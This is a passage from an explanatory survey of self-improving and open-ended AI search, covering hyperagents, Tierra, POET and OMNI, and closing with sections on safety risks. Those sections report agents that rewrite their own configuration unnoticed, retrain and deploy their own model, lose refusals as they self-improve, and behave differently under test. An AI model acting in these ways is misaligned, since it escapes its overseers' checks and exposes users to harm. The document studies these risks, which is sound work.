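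Besides coding, the researchers tried it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on writing reward functions, the scoring rules by which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. Each system ran five times, for 100 rounds each time. The table gives median scores on tasks that the agents hadn't seen.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
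| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did much better than the original system, but their lead over the version that engineers had adapted wasn't statistically significant. Hyperagents seem to have automated the engineers' work without clearly improving on it. On paper decisions, the starting agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so some of the progress was learning the format. On Polyglot, hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine made similar gains.

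A further experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from these runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent typically scored 0, while the evolved hyperagents produced graders that scored 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is the part that makes changes.

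The meta agents had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory for storing conclusions. In one entry, a meta agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, and that generation 64 was better balanced. It recommended combining the two in the next version, which was a prediction based on the record of earlier trials.

Here too the starting agent couldn't produce the right format, which exaggerates the difference. The advantage also faded with time. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and ones that started from scratch reached 0.610, which isn't a significant gap.

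Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement, in which each gain makes the next one larger or quicker. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first improvement, however often an agent rewrites itself.

Other systems can change other parts of the process. Dream-RSI improves its exploration strategy by replaying records of past searches in simulation, but leaves its coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent, so part of the selection criterion changes as well. But the reviewer only gives an extra signal before the full Polyglot test, which people wrote. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026),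 an agent that designs optimization algorithms can edit itself, but the system still picks parents by a rule borrowed from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Can foresight replace trials?

If predictions are good enough, a search should need fewer trials. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tried to show this with an agent that follows the scientific method. Before each change to a program, the agent had to write down a hypothesis and predict a range for the next score. Afterwards it had to explain any difference between the prediction and the result. If progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

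The task was to find DNA motifs, the short and slightly variable sequences that a particular protein binds to. The resulting program scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, where guessing scores 0.5. STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803, and the new program ran 11 times as fast. Smith notes that producing the program took 2,100 calls to a language model, while FunSearch generated two million programs for one mathematical problem.

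That comparison is weak evidence about foresight. FunSearch was looking for a large combinatorial object called an admissible set, a task that can't be compared on a common scale with finding DNA motifs. The units differ too. Smith's agent used an average of 106,000 tokens per call, or 229 million in total. FunSearch's programs were short functions, and if each took about 200 tokens to write, two million of them would come to 400 million tokens. On that rough estimate, the thousandfold difference is only about twofold when measured in tokens.

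Smith then tested ten versions of the method in a preregistered study, most of them with some part removed, and the results contradicted the original idea. Each version was run about ten times and compared with the best of 15 programs generated independently by the same model, which scored 0.846 on average. The full scientific method averaged only 0.794 after 15 attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Smith used two prompts for independent sampling, and seven of the ten versions failed to beat it with the simpler prompt. A loop that gave the model only the problem, the interface, the baseline program and its last attempt clearly did best, scoring 0.890.

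The agent's predictions were poor. Depending on the version, the actual score fell within the predicted range between 32 and 61 per cent of the time. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions didn't improve during a run. Removing the prediction step didn't make the results worse.

Even the winning loop had partly fitted its programs to the test. On 53 other datasets, its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best from the full method and 0.876 for the best independent sample. Smith concludes that language-model agents only sample and recombine what training has already given them. One model and one task are limited evidence for that claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the open mathematics problems that OpenAI's unreleased model solved. The narrower finding, that making a model write down hypotheses doesn't give it good foresight, is still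 useful. When a test is easy to run, running it may be better than thinking about it for longer.

Planning should matter more when each trial is expensive. Suppose planning costs $10 per experiment and cuts the number of experiments needed from 100 to 50. It then raises the total bill from $100 to $550 if an experiment costs $1, but lowers it from $100,000 to $50,500 if an experiment costs $1,000. Smith's tests were cheap, so the study can't show how well planning would work with expensive ones. But planning would save money there only if it reduced the number of trials, which it didn't do in Smith's study.

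### How far self-improvement has gone

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and hyperagents all change the scaffold but not the weights of the language model, so the model's abilities limit how much they can improve. In principle, an agent could also rewrite the script that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this with the Darwin Gödel Machine because training takes so much computing. Other systems change the weights. In the methods that Ren and colleagues group under improving the model, an agent's own attempts at tasks become training data for the model's next version. These changes take more time and computing than changes to the scaffold, but they affect everything the model does. The agent usually supplies only the experience, though, and a separate training procedure changes the weights.

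A company could also use its models as researchers to develop their successors. If a model did a quarter of the research instantly and nothing else sped up, the research would take three-quarters as long, so it would go about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). The gain would be larger if the model also helped with the work people lead, and smaller if the pace depended mainly on how long experiments take to run.

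By the four tests, this would be more complete self-improvement than that of the published agents in one respect. Some of the research would go into better ways of training later models, so the method of change would change too. But as long as people supervised the work and decided what counts as a better model, the "self" that improved would be a company together with its models.

### Is intelligence a stronger optimizer than evolution?

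Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has long argued that intelligence is a far stronger optimizer than evolution. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he calculates how slowly selection acts. A new mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, because most such mutations die out by chance while they are still rare. One that does spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone, where N is the population size and s is the fitness advantage. In a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations, or about 19,000 years if each generation lasts 25 years, whereas an engineer can copy a good idea in an afternoon.

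Evolution also can't plan. If an improvement requires five changes that are useless separately, evolution can produce it only if they happen to come together, whereas an engineer can make all five on purpose. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) contrasts people, who have improved their tools and methods but haven't redesigned their own brains, with an AI system that could rewrite its own intelligence. The paper argues that such a system would become better at rewriting itself, so its progress could speed up dramatically. The statistician I. J. Good had described a similar "intelligence explosion" in 1966.

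One reply, from Donald Campbell's account of creative thought, is that design includes blind trial and selection. In 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and tested well over a hundred model wings, most of which they never used. People also try out ideas in their heads and drop most of them before anyone else sees them, so an engineer who considers 20 designs and draws one seems to have succeeded at the first attempt. The Gödel machine discards failed proofs in the same way, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to make several attempts and submit one.

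The reply is right that intelligence doesn't remove the need for trials, but most of Yudkowsky's point about strength still holds. Testing a bad wing as a model in a wind tunnel takes an hour, while testing it on a glider can kill the pilot. Trials in thought are faster still, and a designer can work out why one attempt failed and use that in the next. However, these trials are only as good as the designer's understanding of the world, and the agent in Smith's study overrated its own programs.

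The argument that self-directed improvement is faster than selection is weaker for software than for animals. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 768 generations in 11 days, and an evolutionary search can make a better program the main parent in the next round. Much of evolution's slowness comes from long lives and small advantages, and a search over programs has neither. A language model adds better proposals, including sets of changes that work only together.

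The argument from feedback has the least evidence so far. Hyperagents got better at making improvements, but their head start largely disappeared in longer runs.

Foresight can itself come from earlier trials. The Wright brothers tested many wings because they had come to distrust the published tables of lift. Later designers could look up the results of such tests and skip most of the trials.

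## Open-ended search

Almost every search described so far has had a fixed target, such as a better packing of 26 circles or a higher score on a benchmark. Once such a search finds the best answer it can reach, running it longer achieves nothing. Evolution on Earth has gone on for about four billion years and still produces new kinds of organism. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things, and they have been trying to build one on a computer for more than thirty years.

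### What counts as open-ended

The term became prominent in artificial life, a field that tries to create lifelike systems, mostly in software. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* quotes Tim Taylor's 1999 definition, which describes a system whose components keep evolving new forms instead of stopping at an optimal or stable state.

Other definitions require more than new forms. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) requires novelty, functional complexity and adaptation to arise together. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, remarks that most people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity, although evolution could be open-ended without it. Bacteria, for example, might keep evolving new enzymes forever without becoming more complex. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) concludes that no single simple test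 exists, because there are several kinds of open-ended evolution.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a formal test that depends on an observer. The observer sees the system's products in order and uses the first t of them to predict a later one, number T. Call the expected error of that prediction ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

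- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any T, the error ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases.

Suppose an observer who has seen t products predicts product T with an error of T − t. After two products, the error is 8 for product 10 and 18 for product 20, so later products are always harder to predict. After five products, the error for product 10 has fallen to 5, so the observer has learned something from products 3 to 5.

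Whether something is open-ended can depend on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows everything they contain.

| Process | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Television showing random noise | Only until the observer has learned how the noise is distributed | Yes |
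| Television switching between unrelated channels | Yes | No, because past channels don't help to predict the next |
| Search for the best packing of 26 circles | Only until the search settles on a packing | Yes |
| AlphaGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself | Yes, for human players so far | Yes |

AlphaGo's goal was always to win. But its opponent improved whenever it did, so no particular level of play was ever good enough.

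The definition doesn't exclude everything random, though. A point that moves one step left or right at each toss of a coin counts as open-ended. The best forecast of its future position is its current one, and the expected squared error of that forecast is the number of tosses still to come, T − t, the same as in the example above. Hughes and colleagues treat the observer's choice of error measure as a choice of what is interesting, so they could reply that nobody cares where the point goes. But this leaves the observer to answer the hardest question, which is what is worth learning about.

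Nobody can observe a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define finite open-endedness, in which a system meets both conditions up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

### Why life is the standard example

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that evolution produces problems as well as solutions. Trees evolved leaves high above the ground, which gave an advantage to any animal that could reach them. Giraffes and caterpillars evolved very different ways of doing so. Each new species can also be a niche for others. Caterpillars, for example, are food for birds and for wasps that lay eggs inside them, and some of those wasps have parasites of their own.

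Opponents also keep changing. If rabbits get faster, foxes that used to be fast enough go hungry. The Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place, holds that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with their opponents. Parasites may be especially important. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) describes a simple model in which parasites raise the complexity of their hosts and of themselves.

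Natural selection also has no goal that a species could reach. However many descendants an animal leaves, they will also be subject to selection, in an environment they have helped to change.

### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, tried to start such a process in a simulated computer called Tierra. Its memory holds short self-copying programs like Avida's, but Tierra doesn't score them or reward them for tasks. When memory fills up, the system deletes old programs, removing error-prone ones sooner. Ray argued that selection by a criterion written in advance can never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of.

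The first program in Tierra had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. It found its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, calculated its length and called a copying routine. One mutation could turn the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine. But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, although they can't overwrite it, so the offspring reproduced as parasites by using a neighbour's copying routine.

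Some programs evolved resistance to parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control, so the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved that exploited the groups.

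Standish says that Tierra and its successor, Avida, produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but that the novelty then petered out. He measured a program's complexity by estimating how many of its instructions affect its behaviour. During a run of six billion instructions, programs grew from 80 to as many as 526 instructions, but their complexity didn't increase. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared around the middle of the run had a complexity of 34. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* reports a further experiment that also found no open-ended growth.

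The usual explanation is that the programs soon exhausted the opportunities in a simple environment. Avida's organisms did become more complex when researchers rewarded a series of arithmetic tasks, but people had written those tasks. Tierra was also tiny. Its ancestor takes about 800 instructions to copy itself, so six billion instructions allow about seven million births, while a teaspoon of bacterial broth can hold more than a billion cells. Standish accepts that complexity might need a much longer run to build up.

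### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which scores candidates only on how different their behaviour is. Each candidate's score is the average distance between its behaviour and that of its nearest neighbours in the population and in an archive.

The best-known test involves a simulated robot in a maze. If robots score more for finishing closer to the exit, the search favours those that drive into a dead end beside it, because the correct route first leads away from the exit. Novelty search rewards robots for finishing somewhere new, so finishing in the dead end no longer scores well once a few robots have been there. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on a hard maze. Novelty search found the exit in 39 runs, goal-driven search in 3, and random selection of parents in 4, so selecting for closeness to the exit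 did no better than selecting at random.

The result shows that a plausible score can badly mislead a search, but novelty search isn't open-ended in a maze like this. A walled maze has a limited number of places to finish, and once robots have reached them all, nothing new is left. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could always find somewhere new by wandering further away, but novelty search rarely found the exit.

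### POET

A search is less likely to run out of new behaviour if the problems change too. In an earlier system by Jonathan Brant and Stanley, mazes evolved alongside the networks that solved them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. Mazes and networks both became more complex, but the system always discarded a maze that was slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could soon have learned to solve it.

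POET fixes this by training its solvers. It uses obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, pairs each course with a neural network that controls the walker, and repeats three steps:

1. Make random changes to courses whose walkers do well, for example by widening gaps or raising stumps. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard, and keep the most novel of the rest.
2. Train each walker on its own course, using an evolution strategy.
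3. Try walkers on each other's courses, and replace any walker that a visitor outperforms.

POET solved many courses that training from scratch could not solve. Training on a series of courses that got steadily harder toward the target course didn't solve them either. Transfers between courses were essential because the skills needed for one course sometimes developed on another, and nobody could predict which one.

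Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, explain that the original version was bound to run out of novelty because a few hand-picked numbers, such as stump height and gap width, described every course. The new version generates terrain with neural networks, which can produce far more varied shapes. It also counts a course as new if the existing walkers finish in a different order on it, whatever its terrain. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it comes first on a course with high stumps. Hughes and colleagues still expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain it can generate.

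### A language model as the judge of interest

In a very large space of tasks, most of the learnable ones are dull. A robot could arrange the same cutlery in slightly different ways forever and learn a little each time. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to filter out such tasks. The system favours tasks on which the agent is making learning progress, meaning that its success rate is changing. Given what the agent can already do, the language model predicts which other tasks people would find interesting, and the system makes any task it labels boring a thousand times less likely to come up.

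The researchers tested this in Crafter (a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft), in a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and in a simulated kitchen with unlimited tasks. Crafter had 15 interesting tasks, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. The table gives the typical number of tasks an agent learned.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Grid world | Kitchen |
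|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and a language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The model did almost as well as a filter based on the researchers' own idea of what was interesting. This shows that it can recognize what people already find dull, which is easier than judging something unfamiliar. The researchers tested the kitchen agents only on tasks that had come up during training, which favours a method that suggests manageable tasks.

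*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also has the language model write the tasks. For each one, the model writes code for a simulated world, a reward and a check for success. It then compares the task with similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. A simulated robot trains on the tasks that remain, and if it fails one, the model can make that task easier. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, buttons and levers. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. The success checks agreed with human viewers only 73 per cent of the time.

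The number of tasks that were new, solved and interesting was still rising when the runs ended. But this count wasn't an independent measure, because a language model judged which tasks were interesting, as it had during the search. By another measure, how widely the tasks were spread out, the full system also did better than versions without the archive or without the judgement of interest. Those runs skipped the training and assumed the robot could learn every task.

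### Digital Red Queen

Competition can keep changing the target of a search without anyone writing new tasks. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and can overwrite each other's code. A common tactic is to scatter instructions that crash any opponent that runs them.

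Surviving warriors share a reward at every step of a battle. If two warriors fight for a total of two points and one crashes halfway through, the loser gets 0.5 and the winner gets 1.5.

A language model first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these opponents, 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them, so most were specialists.

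In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior against the winners of all earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, warriors from later rounds did better on average against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one warrior beat 80 per cent of these opponents. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77 per cent less common than when each new warrior faced only the latest winner.

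Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in their results against these opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. It may also exaggerate how similar the warriors' behaviour became, because warriors that win in different ways still have similar results. The variety in the code suggests that the narrowing of model edits that Gurkan and colleagues observed isn't the main cause of the convergence.

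The method's design also makes it less open-ended over time. Earlier winners never change, whereas opponents in nature keep evolving. The tenth winner makes up a tenth of the opposition, but the hundredth makes up only a hundredth, so the opposition changes less with each round and the search becomes more like ordinary optimization.

### Only within a space that people fixed?

Gideoni and colleagues call current searches over programs a "confined form of open-endedness", because people design the parts that matter most, including the formulation of the problem. The argument can be set out in four premises:

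1. A search can find only what its programming language can express, and it builds only on what its evaluator rewards.
2. People choose the language, the problem and the evaluator.
3. The search can't change these while it runs.
4. A fixed space eventually runs out of things that are new and worth learning.

If all four hold, the search will stop producing novelty unless people step in.

The first premise is true of any evolutionary search, but the fourth is too strong. There are infinitely many Python programs, and organisms keep finding new ways to live under laws of physics and chemistry that haven't changed since life began. A search runs out of higher scores to reach much sooner than it runs out of new things to try. Infinitely many programs can produce circle packings, for example, but their scores have an upper limit. The argument is stronger if the fourth premise covers only evaluators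 with a highest possible score. It then applies to circle packing and most benchmarks, but not to contests in which the opponents keep improving.

OMNI-EPIC is a partial exception to the second and third premises, because the model writes new problems and rewards during the run. But people chose the physics simulator, the prompts and a robot with only six possible actions. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits the system and suggest letting the system write its own simulators. In principle, it could then create any environment a computer can simulate. However, a system that sets its own problems is also harder for people to direct.

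Hyperagents and Yu and colleagues' agents can rewrite their own search procedure, but people still choose the problems. Yu and colleagues score an algorithm by the fraction of the gap it closes between a starting solution and the best possible one. This score can't exceed 1, so even an agent that completely redesigned its search would eventually have nothing left to gain. The argument therefore applies only in part to each of these systems, and it would apply even less to a system that both wrote its own problems and rewrote its own search.

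### Does a human sense of interest help?

In the OMNI experiments, the language model's judgement widened the search by steering agents away from the repetitive tasks that otherwise took up much of their time. But the model learned what is interesting from human writing. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data can't be open-ended by itself, since an observer who had learned the data well enough would eventually find nothing new in its output. A search that relies on such a model might never get far beyond what people already find interesting.

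However, the model also reads the archive, which may eventually contain tasks unlike anything in its training data. Faldor and colleagues think this could take the search beyond human data. They couldn't find the same environments online, but they don't rule out that the model had seen similar ones.

The effect of a wrong judgement also depends on how the system uses it. OMNI rarely picks tasks it judges boring, so a misjudged task still has a small chance of coming up, whereas OMNI-EPIC discards it. Neither study measured what is lost through filtering. Training some agents on rejected tasks could show whether those tasks lead to skills that the main search never reaches.

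Zhang and colleagues also expect that a search optimizing for the model's ratings will eventually find tasks that the model rates highly but people don't. They suggest correcting the model with new human judgements. This should keep the results interesting to people, but would tie the search more closely to current human taste.

### Is biological evolution unbounded?

It is unclear whether evolution keeps making life more complex, though comparisons with AI usually assume that it never runs out of novelty or complexity. According to *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, individual organisms hardly became more complex during the first two billion years of life. Complex cells arose around two billion years ago and multicellular life around 600 million years ago. There is little clear evidence that organisms have become more complex in the past 540 million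 years, but ecosystems clearly have. If complexity should be measured in ecosystems, Standish's measurements of single programs may have missed some of what happened in Tierra, where much of the novelty lay in how programs exploited each other.

Earth may be unusual in having complex life. As Standish notes, we could only have evolved on a planet where life became complex. We would therefore see a rise in complexity in our own past even if life on almost every other planet had stopped at bacteria, so we can't infer from Earth's history that evolution usually produces complex organisms.

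Evolution on Earth can't go on forever, because the Sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable, but it won't run out of variants. A stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long has 4^1000 possible sequences, or about 10^602, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, evolution has been finitely open-ended for about four billion years, compared with about a month for AdA.

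## Risks when people run the search

People who run a search can stop it, and they decide what it scores and which of its products get used. The products can still do harm if they have faults that nobody noticed, and the more inventive a search is, the harder it is to know which faults to look for.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search involves a tension between creativity and control. In an ordinary search, the designer directly scores what they want, such as a tight packing. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up an environment and some incentives and hopes they lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who influences which products appear without designing any of them.

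The search may reward something other than what the designer wants, and agents that learn may develop desires that differ from what the search rewarded. Both happened in human evolution. It rewarded only survival and reproduction, but it produced intelligence and desires that people can satisfy without having children, as contraception shows.

Ecoffet and colleagues think the second kind of divergence can be good. Love, justice and creativity would suffer if people cared only about leaving descendants, so a designer might want agents that outgrow the incentives that produced them. But we approve of human values partly because they are ours. People who run a search are in the position of a designer who wanted humans only to reproduce, and who would therefore see contraception as a failure.

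Biology gives mixed evidence about how well people can steer such a process. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and tamed foxes in only 30 generations of selection. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were brought in for. The dog and fox breeders kept choosing the parents, whereas the bees and toads bred without supervision. These cases suggest that people can control surprising products if they keep selecting, but they provide less evidence about what happens after release.

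Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest measuring how predictable a search is. Researchers would run it for a while, copy its state, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up with very different products, inspecting one run is little help in predicting the next.

According to a reply in the discussion of *Alignment Newsletter #115*, open-ended search makes the safety problems harder but doesn't change which problems need solving. This seems mostly right, since an ordinary search can also reward the wrong thing. The extra difficulty still matters if it means the usual tests no longer work.

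### Is it enough to test each product?

Testing each product before using it may remove the need to predict what a search will produce, but this works much better for circle packings than for agents. The evaluator checks every circle, and a packing doesn't change afterwards. Agents may keep changing after the tests, and people use them in situations that no test included.

Rare faults are a problem even for an agent that never changes. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 uses. The chance that it gets through 1,000 independent trials without doing so is

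(1 − 1/10,000)^1000 = 0.905

so the tests miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time. It would take about 30,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If people then used the agent a million times, it would delete the wrong file about 100 times.

Testing many candidates and keeping the ones that pass can also leave mostly faulty candidates if their faults rarely appear. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates have a fault that appears on average once in 100 uses, and the other ten have no fault. If each candidate is tested 100 times, about 33 of the faulty ones will pass every trial along with the ten sound ones, so about three-quarters of the candidates kept will be faulty.

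More trials help only if they resemble real use, because no number of trials will reveal a fault that appears only in situations the tests leave out. In an extreme example, Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues add in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025) that a safety check can go out of date. They define the risk of a future product as its expected harm, given what an observer knows now. The next product may have an acceptable level of risk while a later one exceeds it. Because the products of an open-ended search keep getting harder to predict, a check done today is less informative about later ones.

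The later products may still be harmless. POET, for example, could produce unfamiliar obstacle courses forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty alone doesn't imply misalignment, and would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. Their argument is strongest for agents that can act in the world.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. This is too strong as a general law, because a better checker could make a search safer without slowing it down. The claim is more plausible when the total amount of checking is fixed, because a search that produces ten times as many candidates then leaves a tenth as much checking for each.

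Hughes and colleagues want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness at the same time, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system is designed.

Sheth and colleagues describe a reported case in which an agent built with software called OpenClaw changed after people had started using it. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People didn't notice the change in its behaviour until two weeks later.

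### Agents that become less safe as they improve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent makes while improving itself. It covers changes to the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out its steps).

In one experiment, a model updated its weights by inventing coding problems and training on its own solutions. Tests every 10 steps showed that its responses to harmful requests gradually became less safe over 200 steps, even though its training data contained nothing openly harmful. In another experiment, a computer-using agent trained on tasks it had set itself. It stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

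To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent repair software for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. To test workflow, they ran a 20-round search for a better way to organize calls to a different model. They then asked both systems to write harmful code. They also tried a simple fix for each, telling the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules and the second system to consider safety when it combined answers.

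| | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: wrote harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: wrote harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them into one, sometimes favouring a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous. If a single answer is a refusal 36.3 per cent of the time, three independent answers are all refusals 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues observed. Answers from one model to the same request aren't really independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Picking the most useful-looking of several answers can therefore remove most refusals without any change to the model.

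Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily until round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then became much less safe. A few rounds before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memories favoured an action that was wrong for the current user. In one of them, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models chose the harmful action in 71.8 per cent of these cases, and never did so without the memories. The cases were designed to elicit the harmful action, so this isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

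The tool experiments used 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered more. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of attempts at the second task were unsafe. About half of these involved a faulty tool, and the rest involved careless use of a sound one. It is hard to tell how much reuse contributed without comparing these agents with ones that write a new tool each time.

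Later experiments give better evidence about causes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark of web tasks, the rate rose from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o.

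Long prompts can also change how a model behaves, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the harmful requests with the memories and 38 per cent with the extra instructions, so the difference came from the content of the memories. An agent learns from records of successful tasks how to finish a job, but learns little about when to refuse one.

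Some of the decline comes from greater competence. In up to 39 per cent of the cases the researchers examined, depending on the model and benchmark, the memories mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Without them, it would have failed at the harmful task for reasons unrelated to safety. Letting agents remember refusals as well made them safer, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests.

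An agent can also save an unsafe success as a reusable skill, which then affects later tasks, as *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) finds.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares each self-improving agent with a copy that can't update itself. The benchmark has 48 task sequences for a personal assistant. In one example, feedback on an early task leads an agent to change its general instructions. The change helps at first, but later the agent reveals access details that the recipient doesn't need, while the unchanged copy keeps them private.

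Das and colleagues search for failures by rewording each task up to five times while keeping its purpose. This can find rare faults that random trials would miss, and the paired copy helps show whether an update caused them. But because the method looks for failures, the results don't show how often these faults would occur in normal use.

In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular tested agents that could change their own underlying model. One model powered both a coding agent and an application the agent maintained. The application had to translate ordinary requests into an invented query language, and it got every test query wrong. The researchers asked the agent to fix this without mentioning training.

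The agent had access to the model's weights and training tools. It retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, which also replaced the model that future copies of the agent would use. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when the application itself had an obvious fix. Capable models suggested retraining even when nothing in the task or the code pointed towards it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

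Retraining a model doesn't require a wish for self-improvement, because it is a normal way to fix wrong answers. The side effects were more worrying. Irregular showed that a retrained model could memorize sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source, and that retraining could remove a learned refusal. Every application and agent that shared the model would inherit these changes.

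### Searching for safety methods

People can also use automated search to make models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a way to train a small open model, run the training for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents could read and extend each other's code, so the process was close to an evolutionary search over training methods.

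For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

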